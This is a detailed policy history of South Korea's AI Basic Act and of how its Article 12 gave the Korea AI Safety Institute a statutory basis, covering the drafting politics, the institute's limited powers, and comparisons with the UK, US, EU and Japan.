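# How South Korea's AI Basic Act gave the Korea AI Safety Institute a legal basis

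## The AI Safety Institute before the law

The Korea AI Safety Institute (AISI) is the South Korean body that tests artificial intelligence systems for dangerous abilities and studies how to make them safer. It opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, as a unit of the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). No statute mentioned it at the time. On 26 December 2024, the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI. Article 12, in force since 22 January 2026, gave a statutory basis to an institute that already had a director, an office and a handful of staff.

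### What an AI safety institute does

Governments began to set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, when Britain founded the first and held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The institutes were meant to give states their own staff to examine the most capable AI models, so that governments would not have to rely on developers' claims about what the models can do. The examiners run a model and try to get it to produce harmful output. According to Kim Dong-won (2026), in the ZDNet Korea article *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, examiners at the Korean institute check whether a model can help with hacking, whether it gives out dangerous biological information, and whether a user can bypass the developer's safeguards.

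*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a survey from the month before Korea's institute opened, found AI safety institutes in seven jurisdictions: the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Testing is usually only part of an institute's work. The American and Japanese institutes combined evaluations with work on technical standards, while Singapore's concentrated on research.

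An AI safety institute without legal powers depends on developers' agreement for the access it needs to test their models properly. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda that let the US institute evaluate their models and give them feedback, according to Maeil Business Newspaper's *Korea officially launches AI Safety Institute*. Korea's institute also started without legal powers, so it too had to obtain access by agreement.

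### From the Seoul summit to Pangyo

The Korean institute began as a pledge at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain co-hosted as the follow-up to the Bletchley Park summit. Opening the summit on 21 May 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol praised the British and American institutes and said that Korea planned to launch one as "a node of the global network" (Yoon, 2024, *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*). The timing suited the United States, which was trying to build that network. On the same day, US Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo published a strategy for the American institute and announced plans to bring the various institutes together in San Francisco later that year, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*.

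An official in Yoon's office said the promised institute would be a national research institution and would open within the year, but that the government was still discussing where to put it, how to set it up and how to fund it (*Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*, The Asia Business Daily).

At a press briefing after the summit's ministerial session on 22 May, the Minister of Science and ICT, Lee Jong-ho, said that the government would open the institute at ETRI (Daum News, *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*, 2024).

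Lee's ministry, the Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology), or MSIT, runs science, telecommunications and digital policy and is responsible for the AI Basic Act. Its 2025 budget was 18.9 trillion won, or $13.2 billion (The Korea Times, 2024). It leaves much of the research it wants done to state-funded institutes that are not departments of the ministry.

ETRI is one of these. It dates from 1976, is headquartered in the science city of Daejeon, and works on telecommunications, media technology, components and AI. MWC Barcelona's *Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute*, a trade-fair profile, lists about 2,700 staff at the end of 2023, including about 1,900 researchers.

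ETRI was a convenient host for a government in a hurry. It already had a payroll, a recruitment office and AI researchers, and the government could set up a unit there without waiting for a new law. On 26 June 2024 the government also allowed state-funded research institutes to spend their technology royalties on staff, and ETRI had earned 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years. The next day ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, told reporters that he could now compete for leading people from the private sector, and he named Ha Jung-woo, the head of AI innovation at Naver Cloud, as a candidate for director. The Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* reports his remarks and the plan to put the new body in Pangyo, well away from ETRI's headquarters in Daejeon.

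The institute's exact role was still fairly vague that summer. *해외 AI안전연구소 추진 현황과 시사점* (2024), a July report by the state software policy think tank SPRi, reviewed the British, American and Japanese institutes for guidance. SPRi expected the Korean institute to develop tests and safety technology, contribute to standards, do policy research, and deal with companies and foreign partners, and wanted it to do so without hampering private innovation. Government officials visited the same three countries, and an advisory committee and a preparatory committee then worked out a plan.

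MSIT presented that plan on 18 October 2024 to the Information and Communication Strategy Committee, a 25-member body that includes the prime minister, other ministers and people from outside government. This was the closest thing to a formal decision to found the institute. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, the committee deliberated and voted on a three-year plan for cloud computing, but the ministry only shared its plans for the safety institute with the members.

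On 12 November 2024, MSIT announced that it had appointed Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, as the institute's first director. His three-year term runs to 11 November 2027. The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* (2024) describes him as a computer engineer by training who had made his name in AI ethics. His official biography, on the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Leadership* page, credits him with contributing "in various capacities" to the AI Basic Act, which was still a bill before parliament when he was appointed.

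Kim's first engagement was a meeting of the international network of safety institutes in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. He represented Korea there a week before his own institute opened.

### The institute at its opening

The new institute was small. Under the October plan, it was to have ten people from ETRI, staff on loan from other organisations, and later about twenty recruits. On opening day it had eight people from ETRI. The Asia Business Daily reported that the number would rise to 18 by January 2025 and eventually to about 30. It contrasted this with Britain's institute, which had about 130 staff and reportedly paid salaries of up to 200 million won a year. The newspaper attributed the Korean institute's staff shortage to its position as an affiliate of ETRI.

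Its reports of the October plan and of the opening give these staff numbers but no budget. Kim said that Korea had set aside money for work against deepfakes (faked images, video or sound of real people) in 2025, and that the institute would run safety evaluations in that field. The institute's budget for 2026 is 8.9 billion won, according to figures Kim Dong-won got from a lawmaker's office. MSIT's total budget for 2025 was about two thousand times that amount.

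The list of tasks was long for so few people. The plan divided the institute into three parts, for policy, evaluation and technology, and gave it the ambition of becoming the AI safety hub of the Asia-Pacific region. Korea AI Safety Institute's *Vision & Mission* page sets out the work in more detail:

- classify the risks of AI and decide which ones the country should deal with first
- develop evaluation methods, and supply the datasets and tools for using them
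- advise the government on policy, including risks to national security
- advise Korean companies on safety
- assess the effects of AI on the economy and employment
- represent Korea in dealings with foreign institutes

Some of the joint work was under way when the institute opened. Korea had agreed with Japan and Singapore to study why AI models answer the same question differently in different languages and cultural settings. It also intended to sign memoranda with both countries, Britain, the US and Canada.

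At the opening ceremony, 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed a memorandum of understanding to work together on research, policy and evaluation, forming a consortium around the institute. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) lists among them the internet companies Naver and Kakao, the telecoms company KT, Seoul National University, Korea University and the technical university KAIST. Some members also built the AI that the institute would most naturally want to test, so it was relying on the goodwill of companies it was supposed to examine.

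Kim told reporters that the institute would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", and that it would make sure Korean AI companies met no obstacles when they expanded abroad. He had already talked to European officials about whether Korean companies that complied with Korean AI law might get some relief from the European rules. He called the institute collaborative partly to reassure an industry that was about to face a new law, but the description was also accurate. The institute could not license a model, fine a company or order anyone to hand over a system for testing, and it still cannot. Two years later, in an interview with Kim Dong-won (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, Kim repeated that the institute neither approves releases nor stops them.

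The institute's first projects were also cooperative. In January 2025 Kim announced that it would work with LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao to build a system for finding and managing the hidden risks of AI. He said in The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director* that the institute would also evaluate AI services but keep the results confidential. Lee Na-yeon (2026) reports in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* that this policy lasted until June 2026, when the institute decided to publish its results step by step.

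### What the institute rested on

Before the AI Basic Act, the institute had very little legal basis. It belonged to an international network, but no statute required anyone to keep it running. MSIT had decided to create it, and ETRI housed it within its own organisation. ETRI's organisation page lists the AI Safety Institute alongside the laboratories for telecommunications and the metaverse. Applicants for jobs at the institute use ETRI's recruitment site, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* page, which suggests that ETRI, and not the institute, is the employer.

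Before the AI Basic Act gave the institute a legal basis, MSIT and ETRI could have given it other tasks, cut its staff, moved it to another host, folded it back into ETRI's laboratories or closed it, all without a vote in the National Assembly. The Assembly had some influence, since it votes on the ministry's budget every year and can question ministers. But Article 57 of the Constitution forbids it to increase a spending item or add a new one without the government's consent, so if a government had dropped the institute from its budget, the Assembly could not have put it back on its own.

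The lack of a legal basis was a weakness because the institute owed its existence to one president's pledge. Yoon lost office through impeachment, and Lee Jae-myung succeeded him in June 2025, as Japan Science and Technology Agency's *韓国李政権の科学技術政策* (2026) notes. The institute survived the change. Governments elsewhere have altered such bodies by announcement. The US institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British one is the AI Security Institute, and neither change of name needed legislation.

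An act of parliament provides a firmer legal basis, though how firm depends on what the act contains. South Korea has many "basic acts". A basic act sets out the aims of policy in a field, assigns responsibility to a ministry, and provides for plans, committees and support programmes to carry them out. English translations often call it a "framework act", as the Belfer Center (2025) does in its memo on Korea. Despite its name, a basic act does not rank above other statutes. Like other basic acts, the AI Basic Act provides for a national plan, a national committee and measures to support industry, but it also places some duties directly on companies, as the summary in the OECD's *인공지능안전연구소* entry shows.

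Like most Korean statutes, the AI Basic Act leaves many details to an enforcement decree. Only the National Assembly can pass, amend or repeal the act. The president issues the decree after the cabinet has discussed it, and a later president can rewrite it without the Assembly's approval. Ministries add their own guidelines below the decree. Being named in the act therefore protected the institute much better than a mention in the decree alone would have, because only the Assembly could remove it.

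Kim had said on opening day that he hoped the Assembly would pass the bill, and within weeks of the vote he was helping to work out its details. The law firm Shin & Kim's *과학기술정보통신부, 2025년 업무계획 발표* (2025) summarises MSIT's work plan of 13 January 2025, which called for the lower-level rules to be ready in the first half of that year. The rules were to include safety standards for "high-impact AI", the Act's term for systems that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields such as health care and lending. Kim told The Asia Business Daily in January that he was working on the criteria for this category and on guidelines for companies. His institute was thus helping to implement the AI Basic Act a year before the Act's provision on the institute took effect.

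## Who drafted the Act and how it passed

Work on the AI Basic Act began almost five years before the institute opened. In its National AI Strategy of December 2019, the government promised a basic law on AI within a year. It also adopted the principle of "allow first, regulate later", under which companies may launch a new technology freely and the state writes rules only once problems appear. That principle later became one of the main obstacles to passing the law.

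MSIT gave the drafting to one of its agencies, the National Information Society Agency (NIA). To help the NIA, MSIT convened an AI Legal System Reform Task Force four times between 2020 and 2023, whose members were mostly lawyers in private practice and academics. This account comes from Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University who took part in the debate over the law (Park, 2026, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*).

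### From the ministry's draft to lawmakers' bills

The Korean government can introduce bills in the National Assembly, but it must then give public notice in advance and assess the regulation's effects. Park writes that ministries often avoid these steps by leaving it to members of the Assembly to introduce the bill. He cites OECD figures showing that the executive initiates only 6% of Korean statutes. Assembly members also introduced the bills behind the AI Basic Act, so the names on those bills are weak evidence of who wrote the text.

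The first AI bill dates from July 2020, according to a press release by the Ministry of Science and ICT. Members of the 21st National Assembly (2020 to 2024) introduced eleven AI bills. Jeong Pil-mo and 22 colleagues introduced one of them on 1 July 2021, with a title similar to the eventual Act's. A month later the Business Software Alliance, a lobby group whose members include Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, asked the government for clearer definitions and warned it to be careful about turning ethical principles into legal rules.

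On 14 February 2023 a subcommittee of the Science and ICT Committee, the standing committee that oversees MSIT, approved a merged bill. Civic groups immediately objected that it promoted industry, included the "allow first" principle and put no real responsibilities on companies. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* that the subcommittee's minutes show no substantial debate on the key issues. Their report is a campaign document produced by two of the groups that fought the bill.

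In August 2023 the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, took a similar position. It recommended that the Assembly delete the "allow first" principle and add human rights impact assessments.

Chang and colleagues write that MSIT was "effectively leading the content" of the bill, and correspondence with civic groups supports this. The groups had sent their criticisms to the Assembly's committee, but the ministry replied, in April 2023. MSIT later agreed to drop the "allow first" principle but not to strengthen companies' duties. According to the same report, MSIT privately told companies that it had "minimally incorporated" the groups' objections.

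In spring 2024 the ministry tried one last time to get the bill passed. On 16 April Vice Minister Kang Do-hyun attended the first meeting of a government panel of 20 legal experts. Some speakers urged the Assembly to pass the bill before its term ended, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations*. On 8 May the minister, Lee Jong-ho, warned that the chance would be gone if the Assembly did not act that month. The ministry also cited the approaching Seoul summit as a reason to pass the bill. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended on 29 May, eight days after Yoon had promised a safety institute at the summit.

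### Which bills mentioned a safety institute

The merged bill of February 2023 almost certainly did not provide for a Korean AI safety institute, because no such institute existed anywhere yet. The idea of a Korean institute entered the legislation in the 22nd Assembly, which opened on 30 May 2024 and had produced nineteen AI bills by November.

In a joint opinion of 31 October 2024, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서*, four civic groups compared the eleven AI bills then pending. Two of the bills, whose lead sponsors were Ahn Cheol-soo and Jeong Jeom-sik of Yoon's People Power Party, had a clause on a safety institute. Seven of the eleven provided for a "national AI centre".

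The full list of sponsors comes from Shin & Kim. An asterisk marks the two bills known to have a safety institute clause. The civic groups' comparison does not cover the bills in the right-hand column, so others may have one too.

| Sponsors | Bills in the October comparison | Other bills in the merger |
|---|---|---|
| People Power Party (ruling party) | Ahn Cheol-soo*, Jeong Jeom-sik*, Kim Seong-won, Bae Jun-young | Jeong Hee-yong |
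| Opposition parties | Cho In-cheol, Min Hyung-bae, Kwon Chil-seung, Han Min-soo, Hwang Hee, Lee Hoon-ki, Kim Woo-young | Lee Jeong-heon, Hwang Jung-a, Lee Hae-min, Chung Dong-young, Choi Min-hee |
| Both sides jointly | | Cho Seung-rae, Lee In-seon |

Jeong's bill is the better guide to what the government wanted. Every member of the People Power Party signed it, and Chang and colleagues describe it as effectively the proposal of the government and the ruling party. They found it similar to the merged bill of 2023 without the "allow first" principle. But it included the safety institute, and it was the only one of the eleven bills to place a general safety duty on generative AI. Jeong had introduced it by 1 July 2024, within six weeks of the Seoul summit. The most likely explanation is that the government wanted a statute to back the president's pledge.

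That is still an inference. Ahn's bill has a lower number than Jeong's, so he introduced his version of the clause first. Neither Park, nor Chang and colleagues, nor the ministry's press release on the Act credits the clause to any person. The ministers publicly appealed for quick passage of the law as a whole, which is not evidence that MSIT asked for this clause.

The civic groups supported founding a safety institute, but they wanted an independent authority to enforce the law. All eleven bills assumed that MSIT would be responsible for it. The groups argued in the joint opinion that MSIT leaned towards promoting industry and had shown neither expertise nor interest in safety and human rights.

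### The merger and the votes

The Science and ICT Committee held a public hearing on the AI bills on 24 September 2024. Its subcommittee then merged nineteen bills into one in only two meetings. On 26 November, the day before the institute opened in Pangyo, the full committee unanimously approved the merged bill, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The bill went forward in the name of the committee's chair, Choi Min-hee of the opposition Democratic Party, who had also sponsored one of the original nineteen.

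Park questions the committee's expertise. The committee also oversees broadcasting, one of the most partisan subjects in Korean politics. Eleven of its twenty members were former journalists, and three had a background in science or technology. He blames this for drafting errors such as overlapping rules on AI-generated content. He also writes that members wanted credit for the country's first AI law and worked closely with MSIT to get it. One of them, Lee Hae-min of the Rebuilding Korea Party, later received an Assembly award for her part in the legislation.

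The merger changed more than the wording:

- "High-risk AI" became "high-impact AI", a term from a Canadian bill that never became law.
- The "allow first" principle, which Kim Seong-won and Kim Woo-young had put back into their bills, disappeared for good.
- Kwon Chil-seung's proposal to prohibit some kinds of AI did not survive.
- Companies using high-impact AI would have to "make efforts" to assess its impact on people's rights, much as Lee Hoon-ki had proposed.
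- AI for defence or national security fell outside the law. Chang and colleagues say that the National Intelligence Service, the country's spy agency, had asked for this.

The civic groups had written their own bill, which they submitted as a petition through the Democratic Party legislator Kim Nam-geun on 3 December, a week after the committee voted. That night Yoon declared martial law. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, but the AI bill kept moving because the parties treated it as one of the everyday laws that should not wait for the crisis to end.

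On 17 December the bill reached the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks bills from other committees before the final vote. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports three disputes there. The most important for the safety institute was over Article 40, which lets MSIT investigate suspected violations of the law. Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected that this power was not in the original bills and that adding it while merging them was bad legislative practice. The October comparison gives his complaint some support, since it found little enforcement in the eleven bills. Three let the minister recommend that companies fulfil their duties, but none punished companies for neglecting their duties on high-risk AI. The committee kept Article 40, so the bill that gave the institute its legal basis also gave the ministry the power to investigate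 companies.

The second dispute was over the defence exemption. Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party pointed out that a presidential decree would define its scope, so a government could exempt almost anything. He asked whether the exemption could cover tracking legislators' locations, as had happened during martial law. Science minister Yoo Sang-im answered that the Assembly could pass a separate law on defence AI if it needed one.

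Finally, an official from the culture ministry asked for a rule requiring generative AI developers to disclose a list of their training data. Kim Hyun, also of the Democratic Party, called this unacceptable. Yoo said that Han Duck-soo, the prime minister and by then acting president, had settled the matter that morning, and that the official had not gone through the proper channels.

The committee's chair, Jung Chung-rae, wanted to pass the bill first and fill any gaps by amendment later, and the committee approved it. The companies quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'* were mostly pleased. One industry official said the bill contained "only basic content", so there was little to disagree about, but that companies would object if later rules turned it into regulation.

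The full Assembly passed the bill on 26 December 2024. MSIT's press release on the result gives no vote count, but Chang and colleagues write that the parties passed it without partisan disagreement. The acting president had fifteen days after receiving the bill to send it back, but the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025 as Act No. 20676. It came into force on 22 January 2026.

### What the ministry was after

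Before the vote, MSIT said the law balanced promotion and regulation. Afterwards, it preferred to call it "pro-innovation". Yoo said the Act would end uncertainty for companies, encourage investment and help Korea become one of the world's top three AI powers.

Park argues that the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) chose a "horizontal" law on the European model, with one set of rules for AI in every industry, because it wanted a law quickly and wanted to extend its own authority to AI. The alternative was to leave medical AI to the health regulator, financial AI to the financial regulator, and so on. A horizontal law needs a lead ministry, and MSIT was competing with other ministries for that position.

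When the EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, MSIT's leaders asked Park for his opinion, and he advised them not to copy it. He argued against the European model in a newspaper in 2023. He later chaired a group of legal scholars whose draft amendments became the prototype for a section of the national AI action plan that directs MSIT to revise the Act. He also has a position at the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy, which issued the plan. These roles give him inside knowledge, but also a stake in showing that the ministry should have listened to him. MSIT also funded his research, which if anything might have made him kinder to it.

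Park's evidence on speed is good. Two successive ministers publicly urged the Assembly to hurry, and the civic groups, who disagree with Park about almost everything else, also describe a rushed process. Park concedes that the ministry had a respectable reason to hurry, because the Korean public and press tend to blame the government when an accident happens and no law is in place. But MSIT defended the "allow first" principle in 2023 even though the principle was delaying the bill, which suggests that the ministry cared about the content too.

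The evidence on jurisdiction is weaker. Park relies mainly on the ministry's history. AI policy belongs to the part of MSIT that used to be the communications ministry, which began as a postal agency and gradually extended its control to telecoms, internet providers and online platforms. AI would be the next step. This pattern is suggestive, but it does not establish what officials intended. Officials told Park informally, however, that they mainly wanted a legal basis for supporting the industry, and that they accepted regulation because they needed the support of civic groups and progressive legislators. If so, the regulatory powers were at least partly a concession. Even Article 40 is ambiguous. It gave MSIT more power, but civic groups had complained that the earlier bills were toothless, and they considered the new power one of the Act's improvements.

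The Act does more to promote AI than to regulate it. Park classifies sixteen of its 43 articles as promoting AI and twelve as regulating it, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Yang Seung-yeop's *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025) also concludes that the Act combines protection of rights with promotion of industry but puts more weight on industry. MSIT described the law in similar terms when it took effect, as focused on promoting the industry with the minimum necessary regulation. The civic groups were therefore right that the law leans towards industry, whether or not it should be stricter.

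Park describes the Act as logrolling, in which each side accepts what the others want in return for its own items. The safety institute was easy to include because it let the government honour Yoon's pledge, the civic groups supported it, and it imposed no duties on companies. That probably helps explain why the disputes over the bill were about investigations, defence and copyright, and hardly involved the institute.

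## What Article 12 gives the institute and what it leaves out

Article 12 has four paragraphs, which cover the institute's purpose, tasks, funding and operation. It is in the chapter on government planning, next to the articles on the Presidential Council and the AI Policy Center, according to the Act's official English contents list (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). The safety duties on companies come two chapters later, in Article 32, and the power to investigate is in Article 40.

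### The four paragraphs

The first paragraph of Article 12 allows the Minister of Science and ICT to operate an AI Safety Institute, so that specialists can work to secure "AI safety". It defines AI safety as the state needed to protect people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI, and to maintain a foundation of trust in a society that uses AI. The OECD's summary of the Act mentions only protection from risks.

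This definition is broad enough to include both the risk that a model helps someone make a pathogen and the risk that a scammer uses a cloned voice to take a pensioner's savings. *Definition and Scope of AI Safety*, by Yoo and two institute staff, Noh and Cho, described the term "AI safety" as vague because people confused it with trustworthiness, ethics and robustness. The paper asked whether AI safety was only a technical matter or also included ethics and the responsibilities of companies. Article 12 does not settle this, since "trust" can cover almost anything.

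A broad mandate protects the institute from complaints that it has gone beyond its job, but does little to help it set priorities. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that the Korean Act names no catastrophic risks, so the institute has had to choose its own. Its *AI Safety Assessment* page mentions models that could help people obtain chemical or biological weapons and models that could get around human oversight among the risks that may need management at national level.

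The first paragraph of Article 12 allows the minister to run a safety institute but does not require it. The Korean verb is *unyeonghal su itda*, "may operate". English accounts tend to make the provision sound firmer. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology introduces its translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), by saying that the law "establishes" a safety institute. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the Act as calling on the minister to establish, designate or operate bodies including the institute.

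The second paragraph lists the institute's tasks:

- define and analyse risks to AI safety
- research AI safety policy
- research criteria and methods for evaluating AI safety
- research safety technology and standards
- take part in international exchange and cooperation on AI safety
- give support in making AI systems safe under Article 32, which covers the largest models
- carry out other AI safety projects that a presidential decree specifies

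Most of this is research. The third task is to study how to evaluate AI, but the list doesn't include evaluation itself. The institute does test models, which it can reasonably treat as part of developing its methods or as support under Article 32, but the text gives it no express mandate to examine a particular company's model. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported in January 2026 that the institute would "oversee" assessments of safety and trust, which is more than Article 12 provides for.

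The third paragraph allows the government to contribute to the cost of the institute and its projects, within the limits of the budget. This matters because, under the National Finance Act, the state can pay an institution a "contribution", the usual form of core funding for Korean research bodies, only if a statute provides for it. ETRI already received contributions on other legal grounds, but the institute now has its own legal basis for receiving them. The paragraph sets no amount or minimum, so a government could still cut the institute's funding to almost nothing.

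The fourth paragraph leaves the remaining details to the Enforcement Decree. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* dates the decree (No. 36053) to 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect. Two months earlier, the Ministry of Science and ICT had explained the draft in a press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence*. The draft included provisions on designating and operating the institute and the AI Policy Center. Designation lets the minister give an existing body the statutory role without founding a new organisation. Article 12 does not name ETRI as the host, so a government could move the institute elsewhere without asking the Assembly to amend that article.

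### What the legal basis changes

The Act lists the institute's tasks, so MSIT cannot remove one on its own. MSIT could still close the institute, but the legal basis makes that somewhat harder and more embarrassing, because closure would leave an article of the Act unused and the Assembly would probably notice. The minister could also let the institute go dormant without breaking Article 12, which says only that he "may" operate it.

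Article 12 does not make the institute a legal person. Korean statutes normally grant a body legal personality in a separate sentence, and Article 12 has no such sentence. The institute can therefore have a statutory name and a list of tasks while remaining a unit of ETRI.

Article 12 doesn't give it any power over AI companies either, such as the power to demand a model, data or a test. This is normal for such bodies. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the eleven jurisdictions in their sample that have an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on what it finds. That body, the European AI Office, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models and can fine their developers.

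The Act mainly confirmed an institute that already existed, but Article 11 made the same kind of provision for the AI Policy Center before that body existed. Article 11 allows the minister to designate a centre to help develop AI policy and to help establish and spread international norms. The centre opened at NIA in June 2026, five months after the Act took effect. By then the institute had been at work for a year and a half.

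The institute's work may overlap with the policy centre's. Article 12 gives the institute policy research and international cooperation, and the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy* page adds studies of foreign governance and research on AI ethics and literacy. The policy centre could plausibly claim most of these tasks. The clearest difference is in technical work, where only the institute has a mandate for evaluation methods and for support under Article 32.

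### A developer above the threshold

An example shows how the institute's role differs from the ministry's. Suppose a Korean company trains a language model with 500 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on 40 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb multiplies the two figures and then multiplies the result by six to estimate the total number of arithmetical operations:

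6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶

This puts the model just above the threshold for Article 32, which the draft decree set at 10²⁶ operations. The Ministry of Science and ICT noted that California used the same figure and the EU used a tenth of that. But Digital Today reports that the safety duty applies only to systems that meet all the criteria, and compute is just one of them. Suppose the company's model meets the others too.

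The company must then identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must report the results to MSIT, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. For practical guidance, it can use the safety guidelines the ministry published on the day the Act took effect. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines on AI*, these cover who has to comply, how to deal with foreseeable risks, and how to keep monitoring a system.

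The institute can advise the company on which risks to look for, supply methods for testing the model, and run tests if the company gives it access. The company can also decline and do the work itself. Article 32 requires it to report to the minister, but the law does not require it to deal with the institute.

Officials called these safety duties a world first, although the EU's duties for developers of the largest models had begun to apply in August 2025. Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU and Korea impose binding risk-assessment duties on AI providers across the whole economy. They are less clear about whether Korea also requires developers to have their models evaluated. They list Article 30 among the binding evaluation provisions that reach developers, but they also conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a developer. Article 30's official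 title, "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", fits the second reading better.

If the company submits nothing, or an employee complains that its risk assessment is a sham, Article 40 lets the minister demand data from the company or send officials to investigate, who can inspect its business records on site. The draft decree let the ministry skip an investigation if it already had enough evidence or if someone had complained for an improper purpose. If the ministry finds a violation, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it.

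A fine comes only after that. The Future of Privacy Forum lists three grounds for a fine under Article 43:

- ignoring an order from the ministry
- failing to notify users about high-impact or generative AI
- failing to appoint a required representative in Korea

A bad risk assessment is not on the list, so the company can breach Article 32 and pay no fine if it obeys the order to correct the breach. If it refuses, the maximum fine is 30 million won, which is trivial compared with the cost of training such a model. The ministry also planned a grace period of at least a year, so it would not start fining companies before January 2027. For now the order matters more than the fine, because a large company has to consider its reputation and its relations with the ministry.

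*The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI systems, points out that neither the duties in Article 32 nor those in Article 34, which covers high-impact AI, mention a capability to shut a system down. A company could therefore have thorough risk documents but no reliable way to switch the model off.

Article 40 gives the institute no part in the investigation. The ministry might well want its technical opinion, since few officials can judge a model's safety themselves. Article 39 provides for delegating authority and entrusting tasks, which may let the ministry hand some technical work to another body. But if the institute's staff advised the ministry on a violation, a company that had earlier shown them a model in confidence would have reason to be more careful next time.

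### Reaching foreign developers

The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A large foreign AI company with no office in Korea has to appoint a domestic representative, who submits its safety results and deals with the ministry. The draft decree's criteria for this duty included annual sales of at least 1 trillion won, AI service sales of at least 10 billion won, and an average of at least a million daily users in Korea.

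All of this is between the company and MSIT. The institute cannot use Article 36, the provision on representatives, to obtain a model that a company keeps on servers in the United States. It has to ask, and it reached an agreement with OpenAI on 17 June 2026. An agreement can provide access that Article 12 gives the institute no right to demand, but the developer decides how much to offer and whether to continue. The developer has the most reason to hold back when a test might delay a release.

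Britain's institute works in much the same way. According to Schwab and colleagues, it tests the models that companies choose to submit, but it has no statutory mandate. Its expertise and larger staff have still made it an attractive partner, but its position depends on the government of the day. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the institute's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, from AI safety in general towards national security. A proposed Frontier AI Bill would make evaluations compulsory. A Korean government could shift the emphasis just as quickly, because the definition of AI safety is so broad, but only the Assembly could remove a task from Article 12.

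The American institute also rests on an executive decision. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that the United States has withdrawn from joint testing commitments in the international network. A statute like Korea's would not necessarily have prevented that, because Article 12 lists international cooperation as a task without committing Korea to any particular tests or partners.

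Japan is the closest comparison because it also passed an AI law in 2025. The law's table of contents lists chapters on a national AI plan and an AI Strategy Headquarters, but none on the Japanese safety institute, which is part of a government technology agency. Formal powers may matter less in Japan. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Korea's institute has the clearest statutory basis of the four, but this does not give it better access to models than the others have.

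### Two amendments, and two similar names

The Assembly has changed the AI Basic Act twice since passing it. Act No. 21065 of 1 October 2025 reorganised the ministries and adjusted other statutes to match. The larger amendment, Act No. 21311, passed on 30 December 2025 and became law on 20 January 2026, two days before the AI Basic Act took effect.

Neither seems to have changed what Article 12 gives the institute. The article has the same title in the original Act and the amended one. The changes Shin & Kim describe concern the Presidential Council, support for AI specialists, the use of AI in the public sector, and people who have difficulty using AI products. Some took effect on 22 January 2026, while those that needed more detail had to wait for an amended decree in July.

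The January amendment added two articles that are easy to confuse with Article 12. Article 22-2 deals with establishing and supporting "AI research institutes", and Article 22-3 with research institutions for securing AI technology. In Korean, the term in Article 22-2 is the safety institute's name without the word *anjeon* ("safety"). Both articles are in the chapter on developing technology and industry and are about building Korea's capacity to make AI. They do not expand or replace the safety institute.

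### Proposals to give it more to do

The most specific proposal comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology. Its *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) recommends amending Article 12 to authorise the institute to test AI systems after deployment. It also recommends removing the compute threshold from Article 32, arguing that compute is a poor predictor of risk.

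There is a good argument for testing after deployment, because people use AI in ways that developers do not foresee, and companies add tools and connections to a model after its release. An express mandate would also end any doubt about whether the institute may test particular products, and would strengthen its case for more evaluators. But the institute can already test any product that is open to the public, and a mandate to test would not by itself oblige a company to give it deeper access. Tests after release also come too late for some dangers, since nobody can recall the copies of a published model that can help make a biological weapon.

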